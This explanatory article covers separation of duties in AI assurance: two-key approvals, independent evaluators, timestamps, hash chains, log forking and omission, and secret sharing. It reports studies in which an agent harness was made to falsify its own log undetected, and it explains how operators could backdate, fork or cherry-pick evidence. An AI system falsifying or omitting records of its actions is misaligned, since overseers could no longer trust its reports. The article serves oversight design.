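# Separation of duties in AI assurance: why some safety controls need a second key holder or an outside issuer

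## What separation of duties means in AI assurance

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single party can complete or certify it alone. Accountants and bankers relied on it long before computers, and computer scientists took it up in the 1970s. A newer use is in AI assurance, the work of producing and judging evidence that an AI system, or the company running it, meets stated safety requirements.

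Much of that evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes in the UK and the US also tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies choose. Still, the complaint is common. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American plans for independent assessment, which range from state and federal bills to schemes from the industry itself.

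### Two launch keys and a bank payment

The textbook case is the launch procedure for Minuteman nuclear missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how it worked at one launch control centre, Delta One. When a coded order arrived, two officers checked that it was authentic, opened a safe that held two launch keys, and took one each. They had to turn the keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart, so one rogue officer could not turn both. The launch also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post, which guarded against both officers going rogue together. Neither safeguard applied to the President's decision, since the President alone could authorise a launch. Separation of duties protects a particular step in a chain, so anyone assessing such a control should check which step it covers.

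Banks apply the same idea to payments. Transfers through Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's payment service, settle immediately and irrevocably, and can be as large as one cent under $1 billion. *Wire Transfers* (2025), a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, therefore directs them to check that one employee enters a payment order and another approves it. A third person should control access rights, because an administrator who can create user accounts could invent a colleague and approve a payment in that colleague's name. Examiners also check that nobody with authority to send transfers has more than one set of credentials.

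*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a standard definition in its control AC-5, "Separation of Duties". An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access permissions in its computer systems to match. The organisation decides which duties to list, but the guidance includes the example that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so two people who conspire can still defeat a control that relies on separating their duties.

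AC-5 predates most current AI governance and corresponds only loosely to AI standards. Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, an entry in an online library of controls, maps it to clause A.3.2 of ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, and to item GOVERN 3.2 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both provisions concern roles and responsibilities, which is a weaker requirement than separation of duties because a company can define five roles and give them all to the same person.

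### AI assurance and its parties

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as a set of ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use a definition that covers a system's whole life, from design to monitoring after release. They contrast assurance with audit, which they describe as more punitive and focused mainly on outcomes, mostly after deployment.

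Brundage and colleagues draw the line differently, using "audit" for something nearly as broad: a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Their more useful distinction is between verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. Checking the claim "this is the model we tested" is verification, while judging whether the model makes too many mistakes about drug doses is evaluation and requires someone to decide how many is too many.

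The operator is the party that builds or runs the AI system and makes the claim. The relying party acts on the claim, such as a customer who buys the system, an insurer who covers it, or a regulator who permits it. An outside evaluator, which the operator does not control, may test or audit the system. An external issuer may supply a signed item that the operator cannot make for itself.

The common phrase "third party" can include people inside the company. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so an employee from another department would qualify. That employee may well catch errors the team has missed, but an insurer has little reason to treat the employee's report as independent of the company.

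### Second key holder, separate evaluator, external issuer

Discussions of AI oversight often confuse three arrangements that each involve another person or organization. The arrangements guard against different failures, and having one does not mean having the others.

With a second key holder, actions such as replacing the model on a live server, publishing a new release or switching off the logs need two approvals. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "separation of privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that became a foundation of computer security. They explain that once a mechanism needs two keys, its owner can physically separate them and make different people, programs or organisations responsible for each. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the mechanism protects. This helps guard against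 misuse of power, including by a thief who has stolen one person's password. The simplest version is two-of-two, which k-of-n schemes generalise by allowing any k of n key holders to act.

NIST has a separate entry for this arrangement, called "dual authorization". NIST suggests rotating the people who approve, to make collusion harder, and asks organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second approval in an emergency. A second key holder who approves every request adds little except delay. The US Air Force's two-person rule also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice when the other does it wrongly.

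A separate evaluator judges the evidence and may have no power to stop anything. The separation is meant to guard against biased judgement, which can occur without dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early, and a tendency in close-knit teams to keep doubts quiet. An outside evaluator has less reason to want a particular answer, but can judge only what the operator submits. If the operator submits one model for testing and sells another, the evaluator's report may be accurate about the tested model but not apply to the one sold.

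An external issuer need not judge or approve anything, and need not understand AI. A postal clerk who stamps a letter does not read it, yet the postmark is evidence that the letter existed by that day. The digital equivalents include:

- a timestamp, a signed statement that a document existed by a certain time;
- a challenge, an unpredictable number that the operator must work into its answer, so that the answer cannot be older than the challenge;
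- a checkpoint, a signed statement of what a record contained at a given moment (machine-learning engineers use the same word for a saved copy of a model's weights, which is something else).

These items address altered or backdated records. They leave the quality of the records alone: a perfectly timestamped log can preserve a worthless test.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. An audit firm might judge the tests, hold one of the release keys and issue a dated certificate. That saves money, but it makes the firm a new single party on whom everything depends.

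### Hashes, keys and signatures

Three technical ideas carry most of the cryptography in this field, and none of them needs mathematics to follow.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a digital file. A hash function computes a string of fixed length from a file of any size; the widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same hash, but changing a single digit among the billions of numbers that make up an AI model produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a model today and keep the model secret. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one.

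But a hash doesn't show who made it, since anyone can compute one. To identify themselves, signers generate a pair of keys, which are two very large, mathematically linked numbers. They keep the private key secret and make the public key available to everyone. The signer's software creates a digital signature by combining the private key with the hash of a document. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches this exact document and key, without learning the private key. The check fails if even one character of the document changes. Readers also need to know whose public key they are using, so an issuer signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a named party.

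A valid signature shows only that somebody with access to the private key signed the content. The content may still be false, and the signer can enter any date. If two people have copies of the same key, the signature cannot show which of them used it or whether both agreed. Better cryptography of the same kind would not solve these problems. Checking whether the content is true requires an evaluator, establishing the date requires an outside issuer, and showing who signed and whether both agreed requires each person to have a separate key.

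### How independent is independent?

Engineers of critical software faced this question decades before AI companies did. Their reference is IEEE 1012, a standard on verification and validation, which means checking that a product conforms to its requirements and serves its intended use. IEEE (2025) published the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, in August 2025. An annex to the 2012 edition (IEEE, 2012) defines independent verification and validation, and the standard's approach divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* explains what each part requires. A committee wrote it in the early 1990s while reviewing NASA's Space Shuttle software.

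**Technical independence** means that the checkers did not help build the system and that they form their understanding of the problem independently of those who did. They should also use their own tools. Where that is impractical, they should test the shared tools first, because a fault in a tool could hide a fault in the product.

**Managerial independence** means the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and decide which problems need action. Ideally they report their findings to the developers and the developers' managers at the same time.

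**Financial independence** puts the checkers' budget under outside control, so that nobody on the development side can divert the money or use it to pressure the checkers.

Real arrangements meet these conditions to varying degrees. The US Navy met all three on its Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. At NASA, the safety office of the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director, but part of its funding came from that programme. An AI auditor paid by the company it audits is in a similar position, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. The National Academies rank the "embedded" team lowest, because it answers to the same managers as the developers, uses the same checklists and sits in the same reviews. The committee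 thought such a team could barely count as independent, and warned that it might unknowingly approve faulty group decisions.

The three dimensions are a good test for nominal separation, in which two roles are distinct on paper but share a controller, an information source or a cause of failure. They also help explain correlated error, the tendency of two checkers to miss the same faults. For example, two evaluators from different firms with separate budgets can still run the same flawed test.

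The US Air Force told the committee that the farther a checking team stood from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. This delay matters more for AI than it did for the Shuttle. Brundage and colleagues observe that changes to a model, the software around it or its users' behaviour can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A somewhat less independent report on the current model may be more useful to a customer than a very independent report on last month's.

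### A company of two

Even a very small company may have to show that it separates duties. In a hypothetical example, two founders with no other staff download an open-weight model, whose developer has released its numerical parameters for anyone to use. They train it further on medical correspondence and sell it to clinics as a tool for summarising patient records. Before signing a contract, a clinic asks them to show that the model in use is the one they tested, that they tested it before release, and that neither founder can change it alone.

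The founders are the operator, and the clinic and its insurer are relying parties. Suppose the founders are honest and competent, and they hash the model on the day of the test, then write and sign a report. The clinic has the hash, but the founders control the server that answers its requests, so it has to trust them that the same file is running there. It also has to trust the date, because the founders entered it themselves. The founders promise that both of them approve every change, but a founder who holds the administrator's password could make changes alone.

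The founders also can't easily evaluate each other. Both built the system, neither has a superior, and both depend on sales for their income, so they fail on all three dimensions of independence. Much of the current thinking about AI audits also doesn't address their situation. Brundage and colleagues design their scheme for frontier developers with closed-weight models and leave aside companies that deploy other firms' systems without significantly extending their capabilities. They add that an audit of a downstream business would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

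The founders can come closest to meeting the demand for a second key holder because there are two of them. Where a bank has too few staff to separate duties, the FDIC tells examiners to look for compensating controls (substitute safeguards), and the example in its manual is dual approval. Dual approval still requires two people, and it works only if each founder can refuse in practice.

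## Why one party cannot prove some things about itself

The two founders could send the clinic more evidence, such as longer logs, a signature on every entry, or a hash of every test result, but this would not resolve its doubts because they would have made all of it themselves. Even if the founders are honest, the clinic cannot distinguish their evidence from what a dishonest pair with the same keys and server could have sent.

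### The same files from honest and dishonest founders

The argument has four steps.

1. The clinic can judge only by what it receives.
2. The founders produced everything it receives, using keys and data that they hold.
3. A dishonest pair with the same keys could run the same software on invented data and send identical files.
4. If the clinic accepts the honest founders' files, it would also accept the dishonest pair's. A clinic that wants never to accept a false claim must therefore turn both away.

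Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this for the logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. In Zhao's model, the audited party writes and signs its own records. It may omit actions but never invents them. If two possible histories would produce the same records, and a claim is true in only one of them, an auditor who never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable" in both. Real operators can also invent entries, which gives them more ways to deceive.

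Stronger cryptography doesn't solve the founders' problem, because dishonest founders could use it too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the software that calls tools for a model and records what happened. They gave the harness a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, and made it falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. They also examined sixteen frameworks for running agents, and in every one the harness was the only writer of the record.

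The clinic may still have good reason to believe the founders. It may have known them for years, or the contract may penalize lying. A signature helps because the founders can't easily disown a statement they signed. But the clinic's confidence then comes from knowing the founders and from the contract, which are both outside the files.

Four common requirements in AI assurance run into this problem, and each calls for a different kind of outside help.

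### Proof that two people approved

Suppose the founders send a log in which every change to the model carries two valid signatures, one in each founder's name. A founder who runs the signing system could have created both keys. *NovaFabric*, a recorder for AI agents with a two-person approval step, has this weakness. According to its documentation (2026), the link between a signature and a person "is exactly as strong as the operator's trust list". Whoever controls the list therefore decides which person each key represents.

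At minimum, someone outside the founder's control must hold a second key that the founder has never been able to use, and the clinic must get the matching public key directly from that person. For example, each founder could generate a key on a separate device and give the public half to the clinic in person. Neither founder could then impersonate the other, but a founder could still lend out the device or approve changes without reading them.

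The approval also has to cover the particular action. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent sends a document to a press address, and the agent's own chat interface logs a confirmation under a user's account. The firm's authorisation server, which the agent does not control, has a complete log with no approval for that recipient and attachment. The firm's policy required one, so the claim fails. If the firm had kept only the chat log, an auditor could not have reached a verdict. Even an approval on the server would not show what the approver understood.

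### Counting controllers instead of components

Two signatures also give little protection if someone can make the change without them. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, which they credited to the computer scientist Roger Needham, helps only if different parties hold the keys. In the same 1975 paper, they were sceptical of systems that record their own break-ins, because a clever attacker can also undo the internal record.

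In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson drew on accounting practice to extend the idea from locks to judgements about whether a procedure is correct. Under their rule, a person who can certify that a procedure handles data correctly must have no right to run it. The founder who wrote the script for releasing a new model could not both vouch for the script and use it.

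Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to test whether such a division is real. They count control domains, which they call "trust domains", instead of components. A domain contains everything that shares an administrator, a set of keys, a power to update or some other common control. Two approval programs on one server therefore count as one if the same founder administers both. The analyst lists every route to the action, including software updates, password recovery and maintenance access, and works out the smallest group of domains that could complete each route. A second component adds nothing if the controller of the first can do any of the following:

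- change its rules;
- supply everything it needs in order to say yes;
- switch it off;
- go around it.

The three researchers work for a security company and applied the method to a model of its own protocol. The normal route needed five domains to cooperate, but replacing a certificate opened a route that needed only three. This is a useful finding about the design, but it depends on the analyst having thought of every route. The researchers left open whether anyone could bypass the protocol in a deployed system.

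Their framework also covers control of the evidence. A "self-attesting executor" both carries out an action and produces the account of it. In the worse case, called "evidence-control collapse", the same party can also suppress every contrary account and decide which version is official. The founders are in that position as long as the only log is on their server.

### Proof that a record existed by a certain time

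The founders could enter any date they like, and they could also replace the whole log. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a control system that signs every decision, and notes that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. The hash chain wouldn't prevent this, but it would expose the rewrite to anyone who had kept an earlier export, such as a customer who saved last month's copy.

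For a single document, one signed timestamp from an issuer that the founders don't control is enough. The issuer needs only the hash and never sees the report.

The timestamp shows that the report existed by that date, but the report may be much older, and it may be false. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, explain that outside witnesses can expose tampering with a record after someone commits to it, but not fabrication beforehand. The founders could also obtain genuine timestamps for ten reports with ten different results, then wait to learn which one a customer would like to see.

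### Proof that everyone saw the same record

The founders might show the clinic a log with no incidents and show their insurer a different log with three. Each log could have valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. Security researchers call this a fork.

In *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, Li, Krohn and colleagues worked out how far users can protect themselves against forks when they store files on a server they don't trust. In the simplest version of their design, each time users read or change a file, they check that the history of operations still includes their own last one, then sign the complete history. If the server hides Alice's change from Bob, the two sign incompatible histories. The server can then never show either of them the other's later operations, because doing so would reveal the fraud. Li and colleagues call this property fork consistency and describe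 it as the strongest integrity guarantee possible without a trusted party online. The server can still discard Alice's change without Bob noticing if she goes offline and he doesn't know she was active.

Alice and Bob can close the gap simply by comparing what they have seen over a channel that the server doesn't control. The clinic and the insurer, for example, could read each other the latest hash over the telephone. Li and colleagues also suggest a "time stamp box", an outside machine that does nothing except update one file every five seconds. Anyone who sees its updates knows that the server can't have separated them from other users for more than the last five seconds.

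A cheat who forks a log leaves evidence behind. *Threshold Logical Clocks* (2019) explains that a dishonest participant in a network must at some point sign two conflicting messages with the same sequence number to show people different histories. Anyone who obtains both messages can prove the deception, but obtaining them may take a long time if somebody who controls the network between the victims helps the cheat.

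Special hardware on the founders' server would not remove the need for comparison. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor meant to run code that the machine's owner can't alter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) assumes such hardware but finds that a malicious server can isolate clients and show them different states, so the clients need their own channel. One outside witness isn't always enough either. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording evidence about AI decisions, lets a reader check that a record is current and that nobody has cut it short, relative to what a witness has seen. But the guarantee covers only the witness statement that reader received, and another reader may have received a different one.

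Even when every reader has the same record, the record may be wrong.

### Proof that nothing unfavourable is missing

Omission is the hardest case. The founders could run a safety test twenty times, fail nineteen times and send the clinic the one success. The result would be real, the timestamp would be correct, and the insurer would receive the same file as the clinic. An outsider can certify only what it receives. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the operator's entries cannot support a claim that nothing is missing, because a violation the operator never recorded changes none of them.

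Checkpoints help detect the loss of existing entries, but they cannot reveal an entry that the operator never made. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a hash chain still passes its check after losing its newest entries, because every remaining link is intact. An outsider who knows how long the chain was yesterday would notice the loss.

An honest operator can still produce an incomplete log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Dai and colleagues found a similar fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, which they ran unmodified. When a model asked for several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of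 SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model, though every record looked complete.

Reading a record carefully doesn't reveal whether something was left out. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether records were faithful, including 14 from which the harness had omitted a reply. Neither model could recognise an omission. One called 7 of the 14 unfaithful but also rejected 5 of 13 honest records, and the other called 8 unfaithful but also rejected 11 of 14 honest records.

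The researchers were able to detect changes to the harness's record because they kept their own ledger at the two points every run had to pass, where the harness called the model and where it acted on its surroundings. They checked the ledger and the record against each other, which exposed what the harness had left out and what it had added. On one set of runs, with every rule fixed before the records existed, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On another set, with five record formats, it caught 109 of 115 alterations.

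The least an outside party must contribute here is therefore an independent record, kept at a point that every relevant event must pass through. Financial auditors do something similar when they start from a supplier's or bank's confirmation and look for the matching entry in the company's books. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway's log contains four. The gateway's log shows that an email is missing from the agent's log, but it can't show who sent that email because the account was shared.

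Such a point exists for some of the founders' claims but not for others. Every request from the clinic leaves the clinic's network, so the clinic can keep its own list of requests and compare it with the founders' log of use. Testing before release has no such point, because the founders have the model's file and can try it on a laptop with nobody watching. An outside evaluator could write a new test, keep the questions secret and run every attempt itself. The founders could then show the clinic all their results on that test, but the clinic still wouldn't see any private tests that went badly.

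One authenticated violation disproves a claim that no violations occurred, even if many other records are missing. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires records that would have shown any violation.

Outsiders' records can be incomplete too. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that saved and hashed web pages from 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read their pages only in part. For 74 of them, the reading ended at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its tool would accept, so the hashes were correct but covered only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want the makers of every important record to state what population it came from, what they left out, and whether the observation finished. *Five Primitives* reports a related mistake in its own system. Its remedy is to treat a log export as incomplete whenever the software can't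 tell whether it is complete.

### Impartial judgement

Judging whether a model is safe enough is different because the founders can do it without anyone else's key or signature. They may do it well, and a customer can learn something from the result. But self-assessment is weak evidence because people tend to overlook the same things when they check their work as they did when they built it, even if they have no wish to sell it.

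A formula from probability theory, which Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to audits, puts a number on this. Suppose two checkers each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ* (the Greek letter rho). A correlation of 0 means that one checker's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. Then

**chance that both miss the fault = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

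The first term is the chance that two independent checkers both miss a fault. The second is the covariance, the extra chance that comes from their tendency to fail together. If each misses 10% of faults, two independent checkers both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. At that correlation, the second checker catches only 45% of the faults the first one missed, compared with 90% if the two were independent. At a correlation of 1, both miss the same 10%, so the second check adds nothing.

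The correlation between pairs of checkers isn't enough to tell whether adding more checkers will help. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44, a figure Ghanem and Al-Bander infer from a published panel of nine AI judges. Two checkers both miss 4.94% of faults. If the correlation arises because some faults are invisible to every checker of that kind, all nine checkers still miss 4.64%. If faults instead range from easy to hard, all nine miss only 0.94%. A buyer who hears that nine models approved a system would need to know which situation applies, and that requires data on panels of at least three checkers.

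An evaluator that is independent of the operator may still tend to miss the same faults as the system it evaluates. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two evaluators of an AI system, an outside firm that uses a model from the same family and an in-house team that uses unrelated technology. In the worst case across four types of fault, they calculate that the outside firm would have an 8.9% chance of finding and reporting a fault the system had missed, compared with 51.6% for the in-house team. These figures depend on assumed inputs, not measurements, but they show why a customer should ask how an evaluator works as well as who pays it. For the founders, a reviewer with different training and tools could be more useful than an outsider who repeats their own tests.

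### Claims anyone can check

The argument from identical files fails when a dishonest party could not have produced the evidence. The clearest case is a mathematical proof that a computer can check, because anyone can run the checking program and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof. The reader still has to check that the theorem means what it seems to mean. A proof that a program never divides by zero gives a clinic little evidence about whether the program summarises patient records correctly.

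A calculation that others can repeat works in much the same way. Zhao published a script for a test of methods that flag AI agents with more permissions than they need. The script covers 1,187 agent configurations, runs in about a second and reproduced the earlier output byte for byte. Nobody has to trust Zhao about the score, which was 0.654 out of 1 for one set of rules. But rerunning the script does not establish what the score means. A method that flags every configuration scored 0.601, and neither score measures how well the rules would work on a new system.

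The founders could support part of their case by giving the clinic the model and a public test set, so that the clinic could repeat the test without relying on their report. But they might not want to hand over the model, which is their main asset, and the repeated test would not show which model was answering requests on their server.

### Collusion

Any division of duties fails if enough of the parties collude. If the colluding parties together hold all the keys and data behind the evidence, they are in effect one operator, and the four steps apply to them just as they did to the founders. Wu and colleagues state that their method does not prove resistance to collusion.

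Designers can only raise the number of conspirators needed to tamper with a shared record. In general, a group that must agree on one record needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* who lie. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes making the required number of conspirators large. If more than 3,000 participants check and sign each new log entry, as many as 1,000 could conspire and still be unable to rewrite the log or show different versions of it. This protects the log's history but does not ensure that its entries are true.

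Two founders who each hold a key have no such margin. If they agree to deceive the clinic, both signatures will still be valid. The clinic can rule out this conspiracy by holding one of the required keys itself, provided the founders cannot change the model without that key.

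## How a key is divided among several holders

If the clinic is to hold one of the keys, the founders need a mechanism that stops them from changing the model without the clinic's key. The four in common use are an approval rule in software, separate signatures, secret sharing and threshold signatures, listed roughly from the simplest to the most resistant to key theft.

### An approval rule in software

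The simplest arrangement uses a program instead of a divided key. The program keeps a list of people who may approve changes and blocks each change until enough of them have clicked "approve".

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this for the documents that AI agents consult, such as a company's pricing policy. In its "governed" mode, every new version of a document starts as a draft that agents can't use until a reviewer publishes it. Nobody can publish a version they wrote, even with reviewer's rights over that document. Every change of status must go through the interface that runs this check, so users can't avoid it by tampering with the program on their own laptops.

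But the check compares two identities, and ContextNest typically identifies people by email address, so a founder with two addresses could presumably write under one and approve under the other. Sulpovar and colleagues leave impersonation to future work. They also say their system provides evidence of tampering by people with legitimate write access but does not prevent it.

A rule like this is cheap and will stop many honest mistakes, but a dishonest administrator of the server can get around it.

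### Separate signatures

In a stronger version, each founder signs the hash of the new model with a separate key, and the server loads the model only if it has a valid signature from every founder. For a *k*-of-*n* scheme, the server holds a list of *n* public keys and requires valid signatures for any *k* of them.

Anyone with the public keys can check the signatures later and see which holders approved. Someone who breaks into the server can't forge a missing signature, but may be able to alter the server so that it stops requiring one. The clinic could do its own checking if it ran the model on its own computers, but it sees only the answers if the founders host the model.

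Other ways of dividing a key have the same weakness. A divided signing key prevents someone from swapping the model only where a machine rejects unsigned files. A divided decryption key can stop one person from reading a stored model, but not from replacing it with a different one.

### Shamir's secret sharing

Sometimes a single secret needs protecting, such as the key that decrypts a backup of the model. Cutting the key in two would be a poor solution, since each holder would know half of it and losing either half would make the key unusable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in *How to Share a Secret*. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

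A small example shows how it works. The arithmetic is "modulo 11", which means that the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, like the hours on an eleven-hour clock. Thus 13 becomes 2, and −4 becomes 7. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

**f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)**

The dealer then gives each holder one point on the line:

- founder A gets f(1) = 10;
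- founder B gets f(2) = 13, which becomes 2;
- the clinic gets f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

The secret is f(0), a point that the dealer gives to nobody. Any two holders can work it out by finding the slope and following the line back to zero:

- **A and B:** the value goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from A's point is 10 − 3 = 7.
- **B and the clinic:** the value goes from 2 to 5 in one step, so the slope is 3. Two steps back from B's point is 2 − 6 = −4, which becomes 7.
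- **A and the clinic:** the value goes from 10 to 5 in two steps, a change of −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The slope is half of that, 3, and 10 − 3 = 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Founder A knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10, modulo 11. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, from a secret of 0 with a slope of 10 to a secret of 10 with a slope of 0. Since the dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven values, A's chance of guessing the secret is still 1 in 11, and more computing power wouldn't improve it. This secrecy depends on allowing every slope and on working modulo 11. If the dealer never used a slope of 0, A could rule out 10 as the secret. With ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, A would know that the secret was below 10.

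A scheme that needs three holders uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

Shamir's basic scheme has three weaknesses. The dealer knows the whole key. So does whoever combines the shares, and a dishonest founder who does this once could keep a copy and never need the other holders again. Holders can also lie about their shares. If B reports 3 instead of 2, the calculation with A gives 6. B knows that adding 1 to the share lowers the answer by 1, so B can work out that the real key is 7, while A is left with the wrong one. More elaborate versions let the holders check one another's shares.

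### Threshold signatures

With a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of the key to compute part of a signature. The holders then combine the parts without ever assembling the key.

The same numbers illustrate this. Suppose that signing a document means multiplying its hash by the key, modulo 11. If the hash is 4 and the key is 7, the signature is 28, which becomes 6. Founder A multiplies 4 by the share 10 and gets 40, which becomes 7. Founder B multiplies 4 by the share 2 and gets 8. These two holders can recover the key by doubling A's share and subtracting B's, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which becomes 7. Doing the same with their partial signatures gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, which is the signature the full key would have produced, without anyone having to put that key together.

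The toy version is insecure, because anyone who knows the hash could divide by it and find the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

The holders can also create a key without a dealer. Each holder picks a random line, gives every other holder one point on it and keeps one. Each then adds the points it has received to the one it kept. The totals lie on a new line, and the key is that line's value at zero, which nobody has seen.

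A threshold signature looks like an ordinary signature from a single key. This is convenient for software that expects one signature, but it can be a drawback in assurance because, in many schemes, the clinic couldn't tell which two holders had signed or whether the key had ever been divided. A threshold signature is a good choice for founders who fear that a thief will copy their release key. If the clinic mainly wants evidence that both founders approved, two separate signatures are simpler and more informative.

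### Theft and lockout

Requiring more keys makes theft harder but also makes it easier for the holders to lock themselves out. Suppose that over some period each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, and that these events are all independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of lockout | Chance of successful theft |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-2 (either key works) | 0.25% | 9.75% |
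| 2-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.116% |

With 2-of-2, losing either key causes a lockout. The chance that both keys survive is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so the chance of lockout is 9.75%. A thief needs both keys, so the chance of theft is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. With 2-of-3, lockout requires the loss of at least two keys. The chance of losing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%, and the chance of losing all three is 0.0125%, for a total of 0.725%. The chance of theft is also 0.725%, by the same calculation.

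More generally, if each key has probability *p* of failing in a given way, the chance that at least *m* of *n* keys fail is

**Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n**

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys from *n*. For theft, *m* is *k*, the number of keys the thief needs. For lockout, *m* is *n* − *k* + 1, the smallest loss that leaves too few keys.

Requiring two founders' keys instead of one cuts the risk of theft to a twentieth but nearly doubles the risk of lockout. Adding a third holder while still requiring only two keys makes both risks lower than with a single key.

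But 2-of-3 wouldn't give the clinic the veto it wanted, since the two founders could still act without it. The rule would have to be "the clinic and either founder". On the same assumptions, the chance of lockout is then 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²) = 5.2%, nearly all of it from the clinic losing its key. The chance of a thief getting the clinic's key and at least one founder's is 0.05 × 0.0975 = 0.49%. This rule also means the clinic can hold up an urgent repair, for instance if its key holder is on holiday.

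The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of these calculations. If the founders store all three keys of a 2-of-3 scheme in the same password manager, a thief needs to break into only that. Even a 1% chance of an event that exposes every key would raise the chance of theft from 0.725% to about 1.7%. The table also leaves out cases where holders keep their keys safe but a fraudster tricks them into approving something, which has happened in real incidents.

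### What an approval must be tied to

If a founder signs only the sentence "I approve the new model", the other founder could attach the signed sentence to a different file or use it again next year.

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, work out the conditions for payments that AI agents propose. Their system issues a token for each approved payment, and the payment goes through only if the token passes four checks:

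1. It is authentic.
2. It matches the hash of this exact payment, including the amount and the recipient.
3. It has not expired.
4. Nobody has used it before.

The system has to mark the token as used in the same step that accepts the payment. Otherwise two copies of a token could arrive together and both succeed.

The same conditions make sense for a new model. The approval should cover the hash of the file, because somebody could give a different file the name "version 2.1". It should probably also cover the settings and standing instructions that the founders supply with the model, since these can change its behaviour as much as new weights can. A time limit prevents a founder from using an approval after the tests behind it have gone out of date. The single-use condition prevents one founder from restoring a faulty model after the founders have withdrawn it, which would otherwise be possible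 because the old approval is still a valid signature on that exact file.

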